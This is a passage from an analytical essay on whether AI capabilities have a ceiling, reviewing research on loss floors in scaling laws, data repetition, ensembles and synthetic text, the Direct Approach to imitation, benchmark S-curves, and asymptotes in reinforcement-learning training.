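The difference had two causes. The original optimisation program had stopped before it reached the best constants, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. Rounding the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also contributed, because it increases the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

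The correction raised the floor by 0.12 nats. With the original unrounded constants, a model trained with about 55 times Chinchilla's compute would reach a loss of 1.82, which no amount of compute could achieve with the corrected constants. Yet both formulas predict the same loss, 2.53, for a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, well within the range of the experiments.

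The floor is hard to pin down because a curve that falls slowly towards a low floor can pass through nearly the same points as one that falls quickly towards a higher floor, and the two curves separate only where there are no data. Besiroglu and colleagues give the floor, E, a standard error of 0.03, which is about a fifth of the roughly 0.16 nats that their fit leaves between Chinchilla and the floor. E still looks like one of the better-known constants when judged by standard errors alone, as the 2,085 in the data term has a standard error of 1,293. These standard errors are valid only if the formula is right.

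Hoffmann and colleagues' formula may not reliably predict the loss of larger models. They noticed that their results curved, so that projections from the smallest models differed from projections from the largest, and they left the matter to future work. *Skaling* (2026) compares their formula, which adds a model-size term to a data term, with one in which the two terms interact. On one collection of runs, both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation in loss. When predicting models bigger than those in the fit, the additive formula's errors were about three times as large as the other's, though the two did about equally well on the most distant runs.

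The fitted floor also varies with the way a model learns. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the additive formula to diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, and reports a higher floor than for models that predict the next token. If E measured only the unpredictability of text, this shouldn't happen. (Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because the loss usually reported for diffusion models is an upper limit on their true error.)

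Even if the law is a poor guide to the lowest reachable loss, it remains useful for its original purpose, which was to help developers divide compute between model size and data. The refit recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds the guidance robust.

### Repeating the same text

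The Chinchilla law assumes that every training token is new. Compute for pre-training is growing much faster than the supply of text, so developers may have to train a model on the same text several times. One full pass through the data is called an epoch.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repetition is worth. The largest had about 9 billion parameters, and the longest runs processed 900 billion tokens. A model that saw 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. After that, the value of each repetition faded. Their formula replaces the number of tokens in the scaling law with an effective number,

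D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and 15 is a constant they fitted to their runs. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the original text, and sixteen passes about 10.5 times. Endless repetition is worth 16 times the original text, and never more. For a fixed dataset, the formula therefore implies a floor well above E.

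In the experiments, too many epochs or parameters could also make the loss rise again because the model overfitted, learning accidental details of its training text that didn't help with new text. Muennighoff and colleagues left this out of their formula because they expected that suitable regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting) could prevent it.

### Training with unlimited compute

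Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. Their models had between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters, so the largest had 140 times as many parameters per token as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

The experiments started with the standard recipe of more epochs and larger models, but this soon led to overfitting. The best loss was 3.75, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

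The first remedy was stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if learning from the data keeps increasing it. When Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, the best setting for their two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With this tuning, loss fell steadily as model size increased, and they could fit a curve with an asymptote of 3.43.

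They then tried ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of documents. As they added more models of 300 million parameters each, the loss approached 3.34. An ensemble of three, with 900 million parameters in total, already had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

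| Recipe, always with the same 200 million tokens | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Standard: more epochs, larger models | 3.75 (measured) |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger single model | 3.43 (extrapolated) |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 (extrapolated) |
| The same, with settings retuned for ensembles | 3.27 (extrapolated) |
| Ever more models, each ever larger | 3.17 (extrapolated) |

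The whole improvement raises the geometric average of the probability the model gives the right token from about 2.4% to about 4.2%.

Each supposed floor was a limit of one way of training. The 3.75 came from overfitting, which weight decay reduced. The 3.43 applied to single models, each trained in one run. Kim and colleagues suggest, following earlier theoretical work, that one run tends to pick up only some of the useful patterns in the data and that separate runs pick up different ones, so an ensemble can use more of them. Retuning helped because ensemble members need different settings from a model used alone. The ensemble did better when its members were trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, even though this made each of them overfit. One such model had a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size, but an ensemble of eight reached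 3.32.

Kim and colleagues also used distillation to get most of the ensemble's gain from a single model. They had the eight-model ensemble generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. This student reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's gain over the best single model and beating the estimated limit for an infinitely large one. So even if an ensemble counts as a different architecture, an ordinary small transformer can hold a better solution than direct training on the original text had found.

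Even a single model, with a loss of 3.71, was a useful teacher. A student of the same size trained on both the real text and the teacher's text reached a loss of about 3.43. A student trained only on the teacher's text did far worse than the teacher, with a loss of 4.07.

Kim and colleagues also express the gains as data efficiency, the factor by which the standard recipe's data would have to grow to match a result. For the joint recipe in the last row of the table, the factor is 5.17. That figure depends on the asymptote of 3.17, which was extrapolated first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The second curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only four points. Repeating the single-model experiments with different random seeds changed the 3.43 by at most 0.02, but nobody ran the same check on the joint recipe, and Kim and colleagues advise readers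 to take the asymptotes "with a grain of salt". The best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, had a data efficiency of 3.75, which is a safer estimate and still large.

When they repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, the advantage over the standard recipe stayed about the same. They then fitted curves to predict the loss with unlimited text, and the standard, regularised and joint recipes had almost the same floor, between 1.89 and 1.96. Recipes that differ by 0.58 nats on 200 million tokens would therefore reach nearly the same loss with unlimited text, as one would expect if all of them approach the unpredictability of the text itself. These fits also have only four points each. Taken at face value, they suggest that a better recipe helps as much as a several-fold increase in data but doesn't lower the floor.

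### Later experiments and synthetic text

Work in 2026 has further lowered the loss reachable with a fixed amount of data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with strong weight decay and added a second task, predicting the next token when some of the earlier tokens are hidden. Adding this task reduced the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much data.

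Most of the apparent weakness of next-token prediction when data are scarce came from poor tuning. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models beat ordinary language models in this setting. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, their diffusion model reached 3.48 and their ordinary model 3.42. They also found that the additive Chinchilla formula fits badly when data are scarce. The formula predicts that a smaller dataset raises every model's loss by the same amount, but in their experiments it raised the loss of large models more.

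Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, asked whether small runs can tell a developer how to train larger ones. With 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe they used for comparison reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 operations and then got worse with more compute. Their own recipe adjusts weight decay and learning rate to the scale of the run and spends additional compute on ensembles. It reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. (These losses aren't comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, because the text is different.)

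They also tried the adjusted settings without ensembles, and the results are a reason to be cautious about asymptotes estimated from fitted curves. The fitted law predicted that loss would fall steadily, but the measured loss drifted away from the prediction and eventually rose, even though the largest runs used only 12 times as much compute as the runs used to fit the law.

Developers can also have a model write additional training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text plus up to 32 rewritten versions of every document. The loss on real web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much data, and then seemed to level off. Using the same kind of synthetic text, but joining all the versions of a document into one long document instead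 of scattering them, raised the gain to 1.64 times as much data. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of a document raised it to 1.80 times, with less sign of levelling off, so this apparent plateau too depended on how the synthetic text was used.

These results don't show how much a model can learn from 200 million tokens alone, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had learned from far more text, did the rewriting. Some of its knowledge may have passed into the synthetic documents. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think this doesn't fully explain the results, but they didn't train a generator from scratch on the limited data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) addresses the same concern with SynPro, a method that ties the synthetic text closely to a limited set of human documents. According to the paper, this can sustain improvement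 without a stronger teacher.

### From small experiments to large models

These experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion different tokens for pre-training from scratch, nearly 900 times fewer than the 2022 model Chinchilla. Baron and colleagues' largest runs used almost 6,000 times less compute than Chinchilla. Methods that reduce overfitting in small models might be of little use to a developer who still has plenty of fresh text, or who already repeats and rewrites data in unpublished ways.

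In one test closer to practice, Kim and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.2 3B, a finished model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens from a collection of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a model trained on all 73 billion tokens in the collection. The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because training on the smaller dataset also used better settings. Even so, it suggests that the gains aren't limited to tiny models.

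A low loss also doesn't show what a model can do, since it is an average over all tokens and most tokens have little to do with research. Xu and colleagues looked at the places where their method had helped most. The right answer there was often a common word or a punctuation mark, made hard to predict by the text before it, such as rare names, mixed scripts or untidy web text. Conversely, an important ability may hardly affect the average. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on spotting the flaw in an experiment, and a model raises the probability it gives that token from 1% to 90%. The loss falls by only 0.00045 nats, far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

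A fitted floor could therefore be correct without showing whether the ceiling is high enough for transformative work. We would have evidence of a low ceiling if several independent recipes, at the scale of the leading models and with compute to spare, converged on the same loss and the resulting models still couldn't do research, even after reinforcement learning and with tools. If models automated research while their loss was well above the floor, the floor would not have been an obstacle, whatever its exact value.

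## Converting loss and compute into performance on tasks

No one can tell from a loss of 1.9 nats per token whether a model could do a scientist's job. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to work out how low the loss would have to be, using a method that became known as the Direct Approach. Other researchers relate training compute directly to test scores. Both methods can give a rough idea of the compute needed for a given level of performance, but they can't locate a ceiling, because the limit in each comes largely from an assumption built into the formula.

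### How long a model can pass for a human

The Direct Approach assumes that a model is competent at a task if nobody can tell its work from a human's. For example, if nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good at producing them, since any weakness would reveal the difference. Perfect imitation would take infinite compute, because loss approaches its minimum but never reaches it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore ask how much text a judge needs to tell the two apart.

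They start by splitting the loss into two parts:

loss = entropy of human text + divergence of the model from human text

The entropy is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The divergence is the model's excess loss over that predictor, in nats per token.

Now imagine an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely human writers and the model each are to produce any given token. She starts at even odds and updates them with every token she reads. If human writers would choose a word 2% of the time and the model 1% of the time, that word doubles the odds that a human wrote the text. In logarithms, these multiplications become additions, and the evidence she gains from a token of human text is, on average, exactly the excess loss. To reach odds of 10 to 1 she needs ln(10), or about 2.3 nats, so

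tokens needed ≈ 2.3 / excess loss per token

An excess of 0.01 nats gives the model away after about 230 tokens, and an excess of 0.001 after about 2,300.

Human judges need more text than this. Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the ideal judge's number by a constant, the slowdown factor. Nobody had measured it, so Epoch AI, where both of them worked, polled its staff and got a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290. (Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment that could replace the guess. Volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who had written it.)

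| Excess loss, nats per token | Tokens an ideal judge needs | Tokens a judge 53 times slower needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 | 490 |
| 0.12 | 19 | 1,000 |
| 0.022 | 105 | 5,500 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 12,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,300 | 120,000 |

The first row is roughly what the original Chinchilla formula predicts for the Chinchilla model. The third row is about what a model would need to pass for a scientist over a whole paper, which Epoch AI takes to average 5,600 tokens.

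The scaling law then converts the required excess loss into compute. With the original constants and the best split between parameters and data, reaching an excess loss of 0.022 nats takes about 4 × 10^30 operations, about six million times what Chinchilla used. Making the horizon ten times longer multiplies the compute by about three million. The result therefore depends heavily on how long a text the model has to sustain. Epoch AI's staff put this length between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens with 80% confidence, which corresponds to a range of about thirteen orders of magnitude in compute.

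Epoch AI combined these guesses with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. The early 2024 version of its model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, though Epoch AI warned that this wasn't its overall view. Changing the inputs can move the date by decades. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* used a slightly different version of the model, with a median of 2033. Requiring a horizon ten times longer moved the median to 2057, and assuming that judges are only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076.

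### If the floor lies above the entropy

All of this treats the fitted loss floor, E, as the entropy of human text. But Kim and colleagues changed the asymptote for the same text by changing the recipe, so a fitted floor can include error that belongs to the recipe or the architecture. If that error never goes away, the excess loss can't fall below it, and the horizon has a maximum:

longest horizon = slowdown factor × 2.3 / (loss floor − entropy of text)

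The two published fits of the Chinchilla data have loss floors about 0.12 nats apart. Suppose the higher floor is right for transformers and the lower one happens to be the true entropy of text. Even with unlimited compute, an ideal judge could then tell the model's writing from a human's after 19 tokens, and a judge 53 times slower could do so after about 1,000, less than a fifth of a scientific paper. If the higher floor is itself the entropy, there is no limit to how much the model could write undetected given unlimited compute. The loss measurements would be identical in both cases, so we can't determine which is true by fitting them.

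Correcting the Chinchilla constants raised the floor by 0.12 nats. For the same reason, Convergence Analysis found that the correction lowered the median compute requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 operations. The measured losses hadn't changed, so a higher floor meant that existing models were already closer to it. Treating the 0.12 nats as permanent error would have led to the opposite conclusion, that no amount of compute is enough.

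An independent estimate of the entropy would settle the matter only if it were very precise. For a model to pass over a whole paper with the slower judge, the gap between floor and entropy must be under about 0.022 nats, while the standard error of the refitted floor is 0.03. Estimates of the entropy are much less certain than that. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four small models predicted text when given more of the preceding text. On web pages, predictions were still improving at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, but on poetry they seemed to plateau. Such measurements give only an upper limit on the entropy. Scheibner and colleagues consider their results on web text consistent with an old conjecture that the unpredictability per character eventually falls to zero. If it does, the entropy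 of long documents could be far below any floor fitted so far.

### Does a model need to imitate, and is imitation enough?

A finite horizon for imitation would not imply a ceiling on ability. Current models learn from success at tasks through reinforcement learning as well as from imitation. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that a program can play Go very well while playing nothing like a human, which is why they claim only an upper bound on the compute that transformative AI requires. Epoch AI calls the bound "soft" and later shrank the estimates towards 10^25 operations, about the size of the largest training run at the time, so that a requirement of 10^32 became 10^30.

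That reply answers the objection that imitation is unnecessary, but it doesn't help if the loss floor exceeds the entropy by more than the task allows, because the upper bound is then infinite. The bound could also be too low if a model can pass the test without being competent.

*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, which is favourable overall, mentions that a model might be nearly indistinguishable from a human but occasionally leave a clear tell. Suppose a model writes perfectly except that, once in 10,000 tokens on average, it produces something no scientist would write. Developers measure loss on human text, where this flaw adds only about 0.0001 nats per token. The formula then implies that an ideal judge would need 23,000 tokens to identify the model, and that a judge 53 times slower would need more than a million. In reality, anyone who recognises the slip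 would catch the model after about 10,000. In research, such rare errors matter more than the average loss, since one invented result can ruin a paper.

Science also involves more than the text of papers. A judge who sees only the paper can't check whether anyone ran the experiment, and the 5,600 tokens leave out most of the reasoning and failed attempts behind it. Barnett and Besiroglu call any choice of the required length extremely speculative. They also acknowledge extrapolating from models trained on internet text to scientific work, and to about 400,000 times the compute of the largest training run at the time.

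The most useful part of the Direct Approach may be the experiment it suggests. Researchers could train successive models to imitate scientists (a chatbot's style would give it away regardless of its ability) and record how much text judges need to read to tell each model from a real scientist. If that amount kept growing past the length of real research documents, the floor on loss would not be an obstacle. If it stalled at a page or two while compute rose a thousandfold, imitation would have a ceiling below the threshold for transformative work, which would then depend on reinforcement learning and tools.

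### From compute straight to test scores

Predicting benchmark scores may not require predicting loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) reports that predicting benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget extrapolates better than going through an intermediate measure.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others, mostly open models released between 2022 and March 2026. Many shared a base model that different people had trained further in different ways. For each of six tests, they examined how high scores reached among models whose base model took a given amount of compute to pre-train.

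They estimated the 98th percentile, because the single best model can mislead. One variant of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on difficult mathematics problems, while the next-best model on the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate why, but they note that such spikes can come from training on the test questions. Their boundary is an S-shaped curve,

score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

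where z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, and y₀, L, a and b are constants to fit. The curve starts near y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L, which can't exceed 100%. The fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one below it, which pushes the curve up to the edge of the cloud of points.

To test whether the boundaries held over time, they divided the models from one public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. If a boundary holds, 98% of the newer models should score below it.

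| Test | Boundary at 10^24 operations | How the boundary held for later models |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 70% | Within 2 points of the intended 98% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56% | Within 2 points |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 54% | Within 2 points |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Too low at first |
| MATH Level 5 (difficult mathematics) | 54% | Too low at first, and again for models released after March 2025 |

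The stability on four tests is real but less impressive than it looks. An error of two points can mean that 4% of new models beat the boundary instead of 2%, twice as many as intended. Across all six tests, a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The check also covered only the range of compute that both periods shared, so it didn't test predictions for larger models. Most of the additional models were small too, built on base models of 1 to 9 billion parameters.

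Mathematics is the exception most relevant to ceilings. In a separate fit that used model size and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the years their data cover. On MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Fitting a curve to the early mathematics scores would have given a low limit for small models, which later small models exceeded.

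The difference is consistent with what post-training can and can't improve. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two tests on which the boundary moved. It seems developers learned to get much better mathematics performance from the same pre-training, but not much more knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between pre-training compute and mathematics scores among leading commercial models, though scores on a difficult subset of GPQA still rose with compute. A curve drawn against pre-training compute can therefore miss most of what drives progress.

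### Why test scores always bend

An S-curve has a flat top, and it is tempting to read the top as the limit of what models can learn. But any score that can't go above 100% has to flatten somewhere, even if ability keeps rising at the same rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a formula that makes this easy to see:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(ability − difficulty))

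Here s describes how sharply a test separates weaker models from stronger ones. In the table, s = 1 and ability rises in equal steps.

| Ability | Score on a test of difficulty 0 | Score on a test of difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

The last step adds less than 2 points on the easier test, where progress appears to be over, but 38 points on the harder one. When Ho and colleagues fitted this formula jointly to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, individual tests levelled off while the estimated ability of the leading models kept rising. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to an older set of six tests, they similarly found that scores had stopped improving from one period to the next, and that extra compute brought little or no gain on five of the tests.

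A fitted limit below 100% may reflect only which models were in the data, rather than a real ceiling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) fits an S-curve to scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using a dataset in which no model scored above 80%. The curve levels off at about 80%, which implies that models could complete a task requiring ten correct answers in a row at most 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the time. The paper attributes this to its fit and the nature of the benchmark. The limit also depends on the formula chosen. For models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, Krajewski and colleagues fit the logarithm of accuracy with a simple power law. This formula approaches 100% accuracy as compute grows, so it cannot produce a lower ceiling.

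A limit below 100% would be convincing if the answer key were correct and the limit persisted in later models with far more compute and different post-training. Whether it lay below the threshold for transformative work would depend on whether the test measured something the work requires. Ho and colleagues' combined scale doesn't resolve this either, because a single number for each model could hide a permanent gap in its abilities.

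## Reinforcement-learning experiments on the highest reachable score

Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and code has come from reinforcement learning, so a ceiling there could matter more than the loss floor of pre-training. Researchers estimate this ceiling much as they estimate the loss floor, by fitting a curve to a training run and reading off the asymptote, but here the curve tracks a score and rises. The best of these forecasts have been accurate for a given model, recipe and set of problems. But the asymptote moves when developers change the recipe or the model, and researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable.

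### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, again with 16 attempts at each. The score, R, is the share of all those attempts that were right. They fitted it with

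R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, and R₀ is the score at the start. A is the asymptote, the score that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs around that point. (A and B have nothing to do with the constants of the same name in the loss formula.)

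Suppose a model starts at 20%, has an asymptote of 60%, and reaches 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours, so C_mid is 2,000. If B is 1, ten times C_mid yields 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91% of the possible gain, and the score is 56%. If B is 2, the same compute yields 99% of the gain.

Khatri and colleagues' main recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of 1.92. Far along such a curve, using ten times the compute cuts the remaining distance to the asymptote by a factor of about 80. In pre-training, using a hundred times the compute only halves the distance to the loss floor. If the formula is right, a developer could be limited by this kind of ceiling in practice, whereas the loss floor is mostly a theoretical limit.

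The highest reachable score, A, depended on the training recipe. ScaleRL reached an A of 0.61, higher than any of the four recipes the researchers adapted from other developers' published work. Some of the differences came from minor implementation details. Reinforcement learning typically uses one program to write solutions and another to update the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update relies on the ratio of those probabilities, so small rounding errors can distort it. Computing the network's last step with more digits raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Someone who had fitted only the lower-precision curve would have mistaken 52% for the model's limit.

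Many popular choices affected only the speed of learning, including how to average over solutions of different lengths, how to rescale the rewards and whether to penalise long answers. The researchers also undid the finished recipe's components one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceiling, A, stayed within about 0.02, which is roughly how much it varied between identical runs. Even the precision fix hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model at that point, though it still helped a larger one. It seems that recipes that are good enough reach about the same ceiling, and that a bad recipe can get stuck well below it.

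Other changes did raise the ceiling of the finished recipe:

| Run | Asymptote A | GPU-hours to reach half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,500 |
| Longer outputs, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,300 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,900 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,200 |

Longer outputs and larger batches slowed learning at first, so a developer who compared short runs would have rejected both. The larger model surpassed the smaller model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

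The most impressive result is a forecast by Khatri and colleagues, who fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours and found that the second half followed it closely. The test was not very demanding, though, because according to the fitted curve the model had already made 93% of its possible gain at the halfway point and would make about 98% by the end. The second half could therefore raise the score by at most three percentage points. The run does show that the score levelled off, near 65%.

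The forecast depended heavily on the formula. When the researchers fitted a power law, the usual choice in pre-training, to the same first half, they got an asymptote of 100%. Leaving out a little more of the early data changed that to 74%. The S-shaped formula gave 64.5% both times, which is good evidence for it in this setting. But they could tell which formula was right only because they had continued training long enough to see the plateau.

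### When the run is too short to show a plateau

Most runs aren't that long. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They then compared the S-curve with a log-linear law,

R = R₀ + b × ln(C/C_ref)

where C_ref is the compute at which the fitted line crosses the starting score. Under this law every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, 0.69 × b, without limit. It has to fail before the score reaches 100%, but it could hold for a long time first.

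Over the first 200 training steps, the two laws fit the scores almost equally well. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the S-curve explained 98.7% of the variation in the scores of the copy that also trained on code, and the log-linear law explained 98.1%. But the S-curve levels off at 46.6%, just above the 46.2% that the model had already scored, while the log-linear law reaches 100% after nearly 300 times as much compute.

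Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to step 350, which almost doubled the compute. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts up to about twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and for the average across tests, but erratic for coding and planning. The researchers didn't test longer forecasts.

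Their fitted asymptotes also changed for reasons unrelated to ability. For one run on the coding test LiveCodeBench, A was 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps, though the scores were the same. They warn that such values do not establish long-run ceilings. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that its data only weakly determined A, and uses the log-linear form instead. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the S-curve to models that prove theorems, and found asymptotes that barely changed when part of the data was missing. It still treats them as a supplement to long runs, because nobody can observe the true value.

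I don't think these results contradict those of Khatri and colleagues.

An S-curve plotted against the logarithm of compute is almost straight around its midpoint, so a run that ends there can't show where the curve will bend. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used about nine times the compute at its midpoint (C_mid). An asymptote estimated from a run that long deserves some trust, but very little if the run hasn't gone that far. Meta has reported log-linear gains during the training of its model Muse Spark, but these don't show whether a plateau is coming, because gains can look log-linear well before one.

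### New abilities or more reliable ones

An A of 0.61 could mean that a model solves every problem in 61% of its attempts, or that it always solves 61% of the problems and never solves the rest. Trying again and checking the answers would bring the score close to 100% in the first case but would not raise it in the second.

To tell such cases apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

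1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves each problem in 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of over 99%. A model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60% on both.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. They tested the models on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from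 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved on a test of school mathematics, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR as currently practised makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and does not teach it new ones. By contrast, a model trained by distillation on the written solutions of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

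One reason to expect this pattern is that the training algorithm compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. If all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the model learns almost nothing from a problem it solves once in 100,000 attempts. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives the strict version of this argument, that standard training can't reach an output whose initial probability is exactly zero. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the obstacle is how many attempts a developer can run.

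But a model's chance of solving a hard problem can change during training. Learning from easier problems may raise that chance until some attempts succeed, and the model can then learn from the hard problem too. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result.

ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer, about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues write that this uncovered solution strategies beyond those of the base model. The 2026 survey more cautiously describes lasting expansion on some difficult coding problems and unfamiliar tasks but plateaus on others.

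*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA on a training run of the same length, shows how such a run can get past a plateau. A penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model made training stable but gradually came to dominate it. When progress stalled, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, and scores often started to rise again. By the end, single-attempt scores had risen by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the run doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do for a model fresh from pre-training.

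Later work looked at individual problems, because an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it increasingly failed on others that it had been able to solve. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

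Cheng and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per problem and found that reinforcement learning raised some scores and lowered others. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B before and after training on mathematics.

| Test | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73% → 87% | 98% → 97% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16% → 33% | 90% → 83% |
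| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 12% → 24% | 77% → 83% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 20% → 26% | 63% → 64% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 4% → 10% | 34% → 51% |

The AIME rows are weak evidence either way. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems. In 1,024 attempts at each, the base model had solved one of them three times and the other once. The gain on BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, is much larger.

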